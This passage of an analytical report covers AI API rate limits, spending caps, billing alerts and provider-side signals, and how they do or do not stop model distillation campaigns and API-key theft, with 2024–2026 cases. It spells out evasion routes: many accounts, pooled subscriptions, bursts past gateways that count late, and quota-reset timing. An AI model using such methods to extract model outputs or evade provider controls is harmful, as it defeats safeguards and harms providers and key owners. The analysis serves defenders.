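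The low maximum has the opposite problem. The final deduction exceeds the reservation because Amazon applies the weight only to actual output. A balance of 10,500 would be enough to start two of these requests, which would end up using 18,000. This kind of reservation limits how much work a customer can start, but it doesn't guarantee that the balance will cover the final deduction.

Microsoft adds an estimate of a request's tokens to the count when the request arrives and leaves it there until the next reset, so customers can hit the limit while their billed usage looks low. OpenAI counts either max_tokens or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request, whichever is larger. Anthropic estimates the input tokens and corrects the estimate as the request runs. It counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum doesn't count against a customer's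 limit.

Gateways often count a request's tokens only after the answer arrives, because they get the true number from the provider's response. In an example from *ai-rate-limiting*, a documentation page for the open-source gateway Apache APISIX, a model has a limit of 100 tokens a minute and a request uses 279. The gateway lets the whole answer through and applies the limit only to later requests.

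This matters more when many requests arrive together. Suppose a copier sends 50 requests at once through a gateway that counts tokens only after each response, and each request produces 20,000 tokens. The gateway admits all 50 because the balance is still positive, and the copier gets a million tokens against a limit of 60,000 per minute. If the gateway uses a bucket that can go below zero, the balance falls to −940,000 and the copier has to wait almost 16 minutes for it to return to zero, so the long-run limit still holds. If the gateway instead resets the count every minute, the copier can do this every minute and get more than 16 times the intended amount.

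A gateway can also fail to count tokens at all. Traefik reads token counts from a field in the provider's response, and if it can't find the field, it treats the count as zero. Traefik chose this to keep the service available and advises companies to test the setting before relying on it.

### Input, output and cached tokens

Someone copying a model wants its output, so a limit on output tokens restricts copying more directly than a limit on all tokens. A combined limit doesn't distinguish between the contract company, which uses ten input tokens for every output token, and someone collecting answers to short mathematics questions, who may get a hundred output tokens for every input token.

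Anthropic sets separate limits for input and output, and allows five times as many input tokens as output tokens. OpenAI publishes a single figure for tokens per minute. AWS uses a combined quota that gives output more weight on one version of its service, and separate quotas on another. Google counts only input tokens in the per-minute limit for its Gemini models. If it were the only limit, an allowance of a million input tokens would let a copier send 10,000 questions of 100 tokens each and collect 100 million tokens of answers, if each answer ran to 10,000 tokens. Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any ten-minute period, and this limit covers output too.

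An output limit separates copiers from honest developers less precisely when the copiers are targeting agents, because agents' long histories make most of the traffic input in both cases.

Much of this input is repeated text, which providers often store in processed form in a cache because that costs them less than having the model read it again. Anthropic and AWS both leave text read from the cache out of their input limits. If 80% of a customer's input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in practice. Providers can instead count cached text at a discount. For customers who had reserved capacity in 2025, Anthropic counted each token read from the cache as a tenth of a token, and each token written to it as 1.25 or 2 tokens. These exemptions make sense for managing capacity, but they also mean that the input limit does little to slow someone copying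 an agent, so most of the protection has to come from the output limit.

Copiers can often wait for their answers, so they can also use batch processing, in which a customer submits a large set of requests and collects the results later. Providers usually limit batches separately. Anthropic lets an entry-level customer have 200,000 batch requests waiting at once, while it reported that DeepSeek's whole campaign involved at least 150,000 exchanges. OpenAI limits the number of input tokens in the batch queue and stops counting them when the job finishes. Neither rule directly limits output, though the monthly dollar quota still applies.

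### One count across many servers

A large provider runs its service on many servers, and one customer's requests may go to different ones. If each of 20 servers kept its own count and allowed the full 60,000 tokens a minute, the customer could use 1.2 million. If each server allowed a twentieth of the limit, or 3,000 tokens, servers would refuse some requests whenever the customer's traffic was spread unevenly across them.

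Gateways that run on several servers usually keep a shared count of each customer's tokens. Traefik keeps its counts in Redis, a fast database that all copies of the gateway can read and update. The gateway has to check the balance and deduct from it in a single step. Otherwise two servers could both read a balance of 20,000 tokens, each admit a request for 20,000, and leave the customer 20,000 over the limit.

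Checking a central database adds a short delay to each request, so a provider may choose to accept some error in enforcing the cap. Microsoft warns that its enforcement across many servers may not be exact. An error of a few percent makes little difference to a provider managing its load, or to a copier who needs billions of tokens.

### Keys, projects and organisations

A cap also depends on what the provider counts as one customer. If each API key had its own allowance, a customer could get more tokens by creating more keys. Google applies its limits for this service to each project, so extra keys within a project don't increase the allowance. OpenAI counts usage by project and by organisation, and Anthropic counts it by organisation.

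Customers can divide their allowance further. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute that restricts one workspace, a subdivision of its account, to 30,000. That leaves at least 10,000 a minute for the other workspaces. A request has to fit within both limits, and the organisation's limit still applies even if the workspace limits add up to more. The contract company could use a workspace limit to stop a faulty test program from taking all the capacity its lawyers need.

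A single customer can also draw on several limits at once. Microsoft gives each subscription a separate quota for every region and model, and recommends that customers who need more capacity spread their requests across regions, which a copier could also do. Anthropic's standard limits for entry-level customers include ten separate allowances for different models or groups of models. A copier willing to use answers from all of them could in theory collect 3.4 million output tokens a minute, more than eight times the limit for Sonnet 5.5 alone. The monthly spending quota is harder to get around because it covers all the models together.

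### Tiers and published limits

Most providers start new customers on low limits and raise them as customers build a history of use and payment. Anthropic may put new organisations on an "Evaluation" tier, below its standard limits, and says this is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. AWS may give new accounts reduced quotas, and its *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* lists payment history and fraudulent use among the reasons AWS may change them later.

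The table lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's published standard limits as of 24 November 2026, and Google's as of July 2026. Anthropic's figures are for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's are for its Astra, Sol and Terra models.

| Provider and tier | How to qualify | Tokens per minute | Spending quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Start | Usage history and account standing | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | $500 a month |
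| Anthropic, Build | As above | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output | $1,000 a month |
| Anthropic, Scale | As above | 4 million input, 800,000 output | $200,000 a month |
| OpenAI, Build | Buy $5 of credit | 1 million | $500 a month |
| OpenAI, Launch | Buy $100 of credit | 4 million | $5,000 a month |
| OpenAI, Grow | Buy $500 of credit | 40 million | $200,000 a month |
| Google, Tier 1 | Link a billing account | Varies by model | $250 |
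| Google, Tier 2 | Pay $100 and wait 3 days | Varies by model | $2,000 |
| Google, Tier 3 | Pay $1,000 and wait 30 days | Varies by model | $20,000 to over $100,000 |

Customers can qualify for a high spending quota by paying far less than it allows them to spend. An OpenAI customer who has bought $500 of credit in total can then spend up to $200,000 a month, and OpenAI's published criteria include no waiting period. Google requires more money and a wait of at least a month. Meeting its criteria is generally enough, although Google reserves the right to refuse an upgrade after a review.

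Google limits spending over ten minutes to $10 for Tier 1 and $200 for the two higher tiers, where the limit applies. At the Tier 1 limit, someone with a stolen key would take more than four hours to reach the $250 cap, which gives the owner some time to react.

Providers also restrict sudden growth in traffic. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours. This helps the provider manage its load and might interrupt a thief trying to work quickly, but it would barely delay someone planning to copy a model over several weeks.

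### Limits on a customer's own users

The provider's limits apply only to its direct customers. Someone trying to copy the model who signs up to the contract company's website as a lawyer uses the company's allowance, and only the company can limit that person separately.

The company needs to identify each user and keep a separate count for each. Traefik can group requests by internet address, by a user identifier that the company attaches to them, or by a group named in the user's login credentials. Internet addresses identify users poorly, because an office may share one and a person may use several. Google's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a similar option in Firebase AI Logic, a tool for adding Google's models to apps.

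Suppose 100 lawyers share the company's 10,000 contracts a month. Each lawyer handles about five contracts on a working day, using 44,000 tokens. A cap of 200,000 tokens per lawyer per day leaves room for 22 contracts, enough for a very busy day. Someone who took over one lawyer's account could use at most 6 million tokens in a 30-day month, which would cost no more than $60 at Sonnet 5.5's prices. A company that knows its users' work can set much tighter caps than a provider that serves thousands of different businesses.

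### How long one account would take

A cap on each customer's tokens slows copying. MiniMax's campaign came to an estimated 26 billion output tokens. Under an assumed cap of 80,000 output tokens a minute, one account would need about 226 days of constant use to generate that many.

That figure is no longer a generous estimate of what a copier can do. *Claude API Token Limits Just Jumped 10x*, a post by the software company MindStudio, reports that in a single day Anthropic raised its lowest tier's output limit from 8,000 to 80,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic has since raised its limits for most models further. The table shows how these increases change the calculation for an account that runs continuously and has no spending quota.

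| Limit | Output tokens a minute | Time for 26 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest tier before the increase | 8,000 | 6.2 years |
| Lowest tier after the increase | 80,000 | 226 days |
| Start tier, Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 100,000 | 181 days |
| Start tier, Sonnet 5.5, November 2026 | 400,000 | 45 days |
| Scale tier, Sonnet 5.5, November 2026 | 2 million | 9 days |

A six-year delay would make the campaign pointless because the provider would have replaced the model many times by then, but a nine-day delay is no obstacle. Anthropic presumably raised its limits because it had more capacity and customers wanted to use it, and weaker protection against copying was a side effect.

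The monthly quota is a stronger limit at the lower tiers. With Sonnet 5.5, the job would take more than 43 years at the Start tier's quota of 50 million output tokens a month. The Scale tier's $200,000 quota buys 20 billion output tokens, which an account could use up in a week.

The account would then have to wait until the first of the next month, when Anthropic resets the quota. But a copier who started four or five days before the end of a month could use two months' quotas one after the other and finish in nine days. A sliding 30-day window would prevent this, because the account would have to wait for its earliest use to pass out of the window. The job would then take about 32 days.

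### When honest customers need as much as copiers

Providers set their limits according to their capacity and their customers' needs, so a quota large enough for a big honest customer is often large enough for a copier too. A cap separates the two only if it is above what the honest customer uses and below what the copier wants, and for many kinds of copying no such cap exists.

If the contract company grew to a million contracts a month, it would use 800 million output tokens a month, nearly seven times the estimated 118 million tokens in the answers behind s1. Any quota that allowed the company to operate would therefore also allow someone to copy a narrow skill. But MiniMax's 26 billion tokens far exceed what the company needs. A monthly quota of a few billion would serve the company, and a single account would need months to complete MiniMax's campaign.

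The rules for raising quotas make the problem worse. AWS gives priority to customers whose traffic uses up their allowance, and may refuse others. Microsoft's Azure has a similar policy, and automatically moves customers to a higher tier when their quota limits their use. These are sensible ways to share scarce capacity, but someone who runs at the limit day and night to copy a model qualifies for a higher quota more easily than most honest businesses.

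Providers could tie each account's quota to its own past use and let it grow slowly, instead of setting one cap for everyone. If a quota started at $500 and doubled every month, an account that always used all of it would not reach MiniMax's 26 billion tokens until early in the tenth month. Honest start-ups sometimes grow faster than that, and the quota would hold them back. A human reviewer could raise their quotas sooner, but this would work only if the reviewer could tell an honest business from a front for someone copying the model.

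Current policies are far from this. The published tiers let customers reach large quotas after modest payments that a company able to fund the training of a competitive model can easily afford. Copiers could still get around stricter tiers, but they would have to open more accounts to do it. Completing a campaign of MiniMax's size within a month would take two accounts on Anthropic's Scale tier and 520 on its Start tier.

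## The case for watching the bill

A token cap has to allow the heaviest use a provider is willing to serve, so someone using a stolen key or copying the model can do anything that fits under it. Billing records, unlike a cap, show what each customer usually spends. A request sent with a stolen key looks the same as one from the key's owner, because the key is valid and the question may be ordinary. But if an account that normally costs $180 a month starts costing $1,700 an hour, anyone who sees the total knows something has happened.

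Spending also measures short questions, long reasoning traces and generated images in the same unit, and nobody has to read a customer's prompts to add it up. False alarms also do little harm. A cap at twice a customer's normal spending would cut the customer off on its busiest day of the year, while an alert at the same level would only send an email. Customers can therefore set alerts much closer to their normal use than they would risk setting a cap.

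The approach has two weaknesses. The figures arrive late, sometimes by a day or more, and the alert goes to whoever holds the account.

### Thresholds, forecasts and anomaly detection

The simplest alert compares the month's spending so far with a fixed amount. OpenAI lets customers choose the amounts. When a customer sets a spending cap on Google's cloud, Google sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of it, and the customer can't change those levels, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Fixed levels can trigger alerts even when spending is normal. A customer who spends $100 a day against a $5,000 budget passes the 50% mark on about the 25th of every normal month, and may soon stop reading the emails.

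A forecast alert goes out when the customer is on course to exceed the budget, even if it hasn't done so yet. AWS offers alerts on both actual and forecast costs, and so does Microsoft. A simple forecast multiplies the average daily spending so far by the number of days in the month. A customer who has spent $1,000 in the first 10 days of a 30-day month is on course for $3,000. (The cloud companies' own forecasts are presumably more elaborate.)

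Anomaly detection compares recent spending with the customer's usual pattern and doesn't require a monthly budget. A basic version might flag any day that costs more than twice the average. AWS offers this as Cost Anomaly Detection. IT Brief UK reported that Google Cloud paired anomaly alerts with its spending caps in July 2026.

### How long usage takes to reach the bill

All these alerts depend on billing data. The model service records the tokens in each request, and a separate system collects the records, applies prices, discounts and credits, and adds the result to the customer's account. The budget service then checks the total at intervals, so the customer gets an alert only after the data has arrived and the next check has run.

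AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that customers may spend past their threshold before the notice reaches them. In a thread on Amazon's help forum, *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, a customer complained that the first alert came when spending was already several times the budget. One reply suggested Cost Anomaly Detection as a quicker alternative, but it can't detect spending until it receives the data.

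Budget alerts on Microsoft's Azure cloud can be even slower. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets, cost data usually becomes available within 8 to 24 hours, and Azure checks budgets against it every 24 hours. If both steps took 24 hours, an alert would arrive two days after the spending that triggered it.

Google tracks costs faster for some services, including its Gemini models, by estimating them from list prices and leaving out discounts and credits, which take longer to work out. Actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear on a billing report, but the estimates support a cap with a delay of about 10 minutes, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. But a customer with a 20% discount and a $5,000 cap would lose service after spending only $4,000.

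### A theft at $2,000 an hour

Suppose a customer spends $100 a day and has a billing alert set at $4,000, which is 80% of their $5,000 monthly budget. By the end of the 10th of the month, they have spent $1,000. At midnight, a thief starts using the customer's key, spending $2,000 an hour.

The thief reaches the $3,000 alert threshold in 1.5 hours. If billing data arrives an hour late, the alert goes out after 2.5 hours, when the thief has spent $5,000. If the data arrives a day late, the alert goes out after 25.5 hours, when the thief has spent $51,000.

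An alert on the rate of spending needs much less evidence. If the customer sets an alert for daily spending above $200, twice the normal amount, the thief triggers it in six minutes. The table also includes an alert for when the simple forecast described above passes $5,000. The table ignores the customer's own spending after midnight, which is only about $4 an hour.

| Alert | Time for the thief to trigger it | Loss with a one-hour delay | Loss with a one-day delay |
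| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of the monthly budget | 1 hour 30 minutes | $5,000 | $51,000 |
| Forecast above $5,000 | 20 minutes | $2,667 | $48,667 |
| A day's spending above $200 | 6 minutes | $2,200 | $48,200 |

Cutting the delay in billing data from a day to an hour saves $46,000 with either alert, while switching from the monthly threshold to the daily one saves $2,800 regardless of the delay. A customer whose billing data is a day old therefore gains little from a more sophisticated alert rule.

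These are the losses when the alert goes out. If the owner is asleep and reads the email seven hours later, the thief takes another $14,000.

A patient thief could avoid all three alerts by using $30 a day, which would bring the daily total to $130 and the monthly total to $3,900, just under the lowest threshold. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's price, the stolen $900 a month would buy about 90 million output tokens, roughly three quarters of the estimated output behind the s1 experiment. To catch this thief, the customer would have to check each key separately and notice that one was being used for work nobody had assigned to it. METR took weeks to notice a far larger theft, of $600,000 in credits.

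### Services that stop at a limit

In the same example, a $5,000 spending cap with a ten-minute delay would limit the loss to about $4,333. The thief would spend the remaining $4,000 in two hours and another $333 before the cap took effect. The customer normally spends $3,000 a month, so it could set the cap at $3,500 and reduce the loss to $2,833.

Not every service offers such a cap:

| Service | What happens at the customer's chosen amount |
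| --- | --- |
| AWS | The customer gets an alert and can attach an automatic action |
| Microsoft Azure | The customer gets an alert and use continues |
| Google Cloud | With a spending cap, the one service it covers stops; only four services are eligible, including the Gemini API |
| OpenAI | With a hard limit, requests fail |
| Mistral | With a workspace limit, requests fail |

Anthropic also lets customers set a limit of their own, in addition to the monthly quota for their tier.

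The AWS action comes closest to a cap among the alert-only services. In AWS's example, a policy stops an account from creating new resources once spending passes 80% of the budget. To stop someone calling a hosted model, the policy would have to block those calls too. It would also take effect only after the next billing update, which may be half a day away.

A cap is more useful when it covers only a small part of the customer's activity. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists separate errors for when an organisation, a project or a single API key reaches its hard limit. The contract company could put a $20 limit on its developers' testing key. A thief who found that key could then spend little more than $20, and the lawyers could keep working.

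Google's cap applies to one service in one project, and customers who buy through a reseller can't use it. Customers still pay for requests already running when the cap takes effect, and for any other usage during the delay. G-gen's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a Japanese test of the feature on a service for running software, found that the cap stopped the service after spending had slightly exceeded the chosen amount.

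Once a customer lifts the cap, it won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount. An owner who finds their website broken and rushes to lift the cap before cancelling the stolen key would have no cap when the thief came back.

Prepaid credit also caps spending. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* describes a scheme in which customers buy credit in advance and draw on it as they use the models. A thief can spend no more than the balance, unless the customer has switched on automatic reloading.

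Customers also depend on the provider to keep offering the cap. In the OpenAI forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, customers complained that the company had turned their monthly cap into an alert without telling them. In May 2026, a customer wrote in another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, that a project had spent $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap. One user there believed that OpenAI's hard limits hadn't worked for about a year, while another insisted that they had worked until five days earlier. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought hard limits back on 22 July.

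Baker argues that a company that earns money from usage will offer or withdraw caps to suit its own billing. Baker writes for Torii, which tracks businesses' software use, and so has an interest in saying that customers need an independent meter. But the incentive Baker describes is real, because a provider earns revenue from a thief's use for as long as the victim has to pay for it.

### Stolen keys from 2024 to 2026

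Sysdig's first account of LLMjacking estimated that a thief using Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, could run up a bill of $46,000 a day. Later in 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that the newer Claude 3 Opus could cost two to three times as much, or roughly $92,000 to $138,000 a day. In October, Sysdig (2024) reported an actual victim who had lost $30,000 in three hours.

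The best-documented case of 2026 involves a Mexican firm whose bill reached $82,314. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* dates the theft to 11 and 12 February and describes the victim as a three-developer start-up. Most of the charges were for Google's Gemini 3 Pro text and image models.

Other victims have described their losses on Google's developer forum. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the owner of a small prototype had left a key in code that the website sent to every visitor's browser. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a family tyre shop in Brazil had created a key in 2021 to show Google Maps on the shop's public website.

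| Date | Victim | Usual spending | Charges | Reported period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Sysdig's unnamed victim | – | $30,000 | 3 hours |
| 11–12 February 2026 | Mexican start-up | $180 a month | $82,314 | 48 hours |
| 28 April 2026 | Idle prototype | Almost nothing | About $6,000 | About 40 minutes |
| 10 June 2026 | Brazilian tyre shop | $44 a month | $7,500, with $6,500 pending | $7,500 within an hour |

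The forum posts come from people asking for refunds and give only one side of each dispute. People with large bills are also the most likely to post, so the cases show what can happen to a small customer but not how often it happens.

The two thefts closely fit the worked example. The February thief spent an average of $1,715 an hour and the April thief about $9,000. A daily billing update might have halved the Mexican firm's loss in February, but it would have come too late in April, when the spending was over in 40 minutes. A $500 cap with a ten-minute delay would have kept the Mexican firm's bill below $800 at the thief's average pace.

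The tyre shop's Maps key was public because it has to be in the page for the map to load. In late 2025, the owner used Google's AI Studio to build a small program for classifying tyres and agreed to switch on the Gemini API. The owner says Google did not warn that every unrestricted key in the same project would then work with Gemini. Another customer, in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, blames a similar change for about $19,000 of charges on a Maps key from 2018. Neither business probably saw itself as a heavy user of AI, so neither had much reason to set an alert for AI charges.

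Google can see such a spike without waiting for the customer. In the April case, its automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards, but the thief had already spent $6,000. The jump was easy to spot because the project had been idle since November 2025.

Google added its ten-minute spending limits to the documentation on 23 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026). Under the $200 limit for higher tiers, the April thief could have spent about $800 in 40 minutes.

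The provider's monthly quotas protect small, established customers less well, because the quotas grow with payment history. Under the rules in Google's *Billing*, a firm that pays $180 a month reaches the top tier in its sixth month. Its quota is then at least $20,000, more than 100 times its normal bill, and anyone who steals its key can spend all of it.

### Three signals in the provider's records

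A provider can compare a customer's usage with what the customer pays, how long it has been a customer and how other customers behave. In their September 2026 advisory on copying by Chinese companies, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies make three such comparisons by monitoring "subscription-to-usage ratios", new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and usage on the scale of a large enterprise.

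Many people pay a flat monthly price for access to a model, and most use far less than the plan allows. An account that uses 15 times what it pays for, month after month, may be shared by several people or run by a program.

Honest businesses usually try a model, build something with it and then gain customers, so their usage grows over weeks or months. A copier arrives with its prompts and software ready, so it can use the maximum rate immediately. At Anthropic's entry-level rate limit for Sonnet 5.5, a new account could spend its whole $500 monthly quota on output in just over two hours. Copiers also need replacement accounts to start quickly because, according to Anthropic, a new account takes over whenever the company bans an old one.

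Some honest customers also start at full speed. A business that moves an established product from another provider brings all its traffic on the first day. A copier can avoid the signal by opening accounts early and increasing their use slowly. This takes time and requires a reserve of accounts, but someone planning a campaign of several months could probably manage it.

An account that belongs to one person should generate roughly as much text as one person can use. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens. An account with enterprise-scale throughput of 50 million tokens a day generates enough for more than 300 such readers.

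This comparison made more sense when people read most of what models wrote. A programmer can now leave several AI agents running overnight and read only their final reports, so an individual's legitimate usage can look like a company's. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that volume alone can't establish malicious use, because large businesses produce some of the same signals. Providers therefore need other evidence, such as the content of the requests, before they ban anyone.

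### Why flat prices attract resellers

Suppose a provider sells a plan for $200 a month. The plan's limits allow $3,000 of use at API prices, but the average subscriber uses $120 worth, so the plan makes money. A reseller buys 100 plans for $20,000 and shares each among many customers, keeping every account close to its limit. The reseller has about $300,000 of use to sell. If it charges a quarter of the API price, it takes in about $75,000, which is $55,000 more than the plans cost.

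The same arithmetic makes subscriptions attractive to anyone trying to copy a model. At Sonnet 5.5's API price, the output from MiniMax's campaign would have cost an estimated $260,000. On this hypothetical plan, 87 subscriptions would supply the same amount of output for $17,400.

The US agencies say Chinese companies saved money this way by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' allegations as lacking factual and legal grounds. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies singled out StepFun, a Chinese AI company, for pooling employees' accounts and balancing the load between them. In load balancing, software sends each new session to an account with unused allowance, so that no account runs out while another sits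 idle.

Comparing usage with payment works well here, but only because the price is flat:

| Account | Monthly payment | Use at API prices | Use divided by payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average subscriber | $200 | $120 | 0.6 |
| Programmer with several agents | $200 | $2,000 | 10 |
| Account shared by a reseller | $200 | $3,000 | 15 |
| Copier on the metered API | $2,000 | $2,000 | 1 |

API customers pay for every token, so the ratio is always one, whether the customer is copying the model or summarising contracts. The signal therefore pushes copiers away from subscriptions and towards the API, where copying costs more. This helps the provider, but the signal doesn't identify copiers willing to pay full price.

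The programmer's ratio shows why the signal is hard to enforce on subscriptions. A limit of 12 would separate the programmer from the reseller in this example, but the reseller could get under it by using each account a little less. At a ratio of 10, it would need 150 plans instead of 100 to supply the same amount, and would still pay only $30,000 for $300,000 of use. Providers could remove the opportunity by making the plans less generous, but this would hurt the honest subscribers who use them most.

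### Accounts that share a card

Payment details can also reveal that seemingly separate accounts have the same owner. Anthropic saw this in DeepSeek's campaign, where accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical patterns with coordinated timing. SecureWorld reports that the US agencies described groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details.

To find such groups, a provider can link any two accounts that share a card, bank account or billing address, then treat each set of linked accounts as one customer and add up its usage. Two accounts in a group don't need to share any of these details directly, as long as a chain of links connects them.

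Suppose a copier repeated MiniMax's campaign in a month using 520 of Anthropic's entry-level accounts, with each account spending $500. No single account would attract attention. If the copier used one card for every ten accounts, the provider would find 52 groups spending $5,000 each, which would still look like 52 small businesses. But if the copier gave the same billing address for every card, all 520 accounts would form one group spending $260,000. The provider needs only a few such mistakes to connect the accounts, so the copier has to keep them separate every time it registers one.

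Shared billing details can have innocent explanations too. A web agency may pay for 30 clients with one card, and many small companies may use the same accountant's address. A shared card or address suggests who is paying, but the provider still has to find out what they are doing. For this reason, eSecurity Planet advises companies to compare payment data with account, network and request data.

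Payment links may also lead to the wrong party. If a proxy network pays with its own cards, the links lead to the reseller, and the copier is only one of its customers. Lawfare describes copying as an offshoot of a wider grey market that sells American AI services to people in mainland China. Its suppliers get around credit card requirements and even live biometric identity checks. Shutting down such a network would cut off the copier, but also many people who only wanted to use a chatbot.

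The evidence from Anthropic's three cases is mixed. The company mentions shared payment methods only for DeepSeek, which ran by far the smallest campaign. It traced Moonshot and MiniMax through information attached to their requests and, in MiniMax's case, the infrastructure behind them. Moonshot used several types of account, which made it harder to see that the accounts were connected.

When a customer uses a model through a cloud company or another intermediary, that company takes the payment, so the model's developer doesn't hold the payment records. The developer may see suspicious requests without knowing whose card paid for them, while the intermediary has the card details but may have no reason to look at the requests. The US agencies want model developers, cloud companies and intermediaries to compare their records, but SecureWorld points out that competing AI companies have no established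 way to share information on this scale.

### A copier who pays on time

A customer's own billing alerts are useful against theft because they reach the account holder rather than the thief, and the account holder knows what normal spending looks like and wants unexpected spending to stop. If someone is using a stolen key to copy the model, cancelling the key also stops that copying.

Someone copying a model through their own account would receive the billing alert themselves, and a research team might even find it useful for keeping to its budget. Anomaly detection that compares an account only with its own past doesn't help much either, because a campaign that runs at a steady pace from the start has similar invoices every month and no earlier period of lower use for comparison.

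The provider has to find this copier by comparing accounts, which works best on copiers trying to save money or hide. Those who buy flat-price plans have unusual ratios, and those who spread their work over hundreds of accounts may reuse a card or an address. A copier willing to pay the API price through a few well-established accounts avoids most of these signals. If two accounts on Anthropic's Scale tier repeated MiniMax's campaign in a month, each would spend about $130,000, and their invoices would look like those of successful software companies.

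## Copiers who spread their requests over many accounts

A copier can spread requests over two large accounts that look like those of a growing software company, or over 20,000 small ones that look like those of separate hobbyists. Each account has its own rate limit and quota, so these caps limit copying only if accounts are hard to get. Providers can ban accounts, demand identity documents and treat linked accounts as one customer, but this takes work and drives away some honest customers. The main dispute over caps is whether a copier can add accounts more easily than a provider can restrict them.

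### How extra accounts shorten the job

A single account limited to 80,000 output tokens a minute would need 226 days to generate the estimated 26 billion tokens of MiniMax's campaign. With *N* accounts working at once, the time falls to

time = total tokens / (*N* × tokens per minute for each account)

With 1,000 accounts, this comes to 325 minutes, or under six hours.

| Accounts | Time at full speed | Output per account | Cost per account at Sonnet 5.5's price |
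| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 226 days | 26 billion tokens | $260,000 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 260 million | $2,600 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 hours | 26 million | $260 |
| 24,000 | 14 minutes | 1.1 million | $11 |

If a copier uses 520 or more accounts, none of them exceeds Anthropic's $500 monthly quota either. To make the 1,000-account campaign take 226 days again, the provider would have to cut each account's limit to 80 output tokens a minute. An honest customer's 200-token email would then use two and a half minutes of allowance.

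A copier would be unwise to run at full speed, because 80 million tokens a minute from new accounts would be hard to miss. But it could easily spread its requests over 30 days, and each of 24,000 accounts would then need only about 18 answers of 2,000 tokens a day.

### Accusations from February to July 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of free-riding on American companies' work. According to TechInformed, OpenAI described "new, obfuscated methods" and the use of third-party services to hide where accounts came from. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect its models' answers automatically. Computer Weekly reports that Google complained the same day of a campaign that had sent Gemini more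 than 100,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with its figures of about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish it, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.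 None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published its report.

The next accusation concerned Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026), Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed the allegations to "technological hegemony anxiety".

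In July, US officials accused Moonshot of copying American technology in its Kimi K3 model. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

### Three disclosures in September

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also repeated the claim about Kimi K3 and named Claude Fable 5 as the source. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations.

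In the advisory, the agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. At least one of the two, the dates or the list, must be wrong. The error doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's smaller details.

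Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies and again attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. On its busiest day, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second.

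Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods. The first averages 640,000 exchanges a day and the second 1.6 million. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic's letter to the senators, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. There is no sign in either case that the accusation deterred Alibaba.

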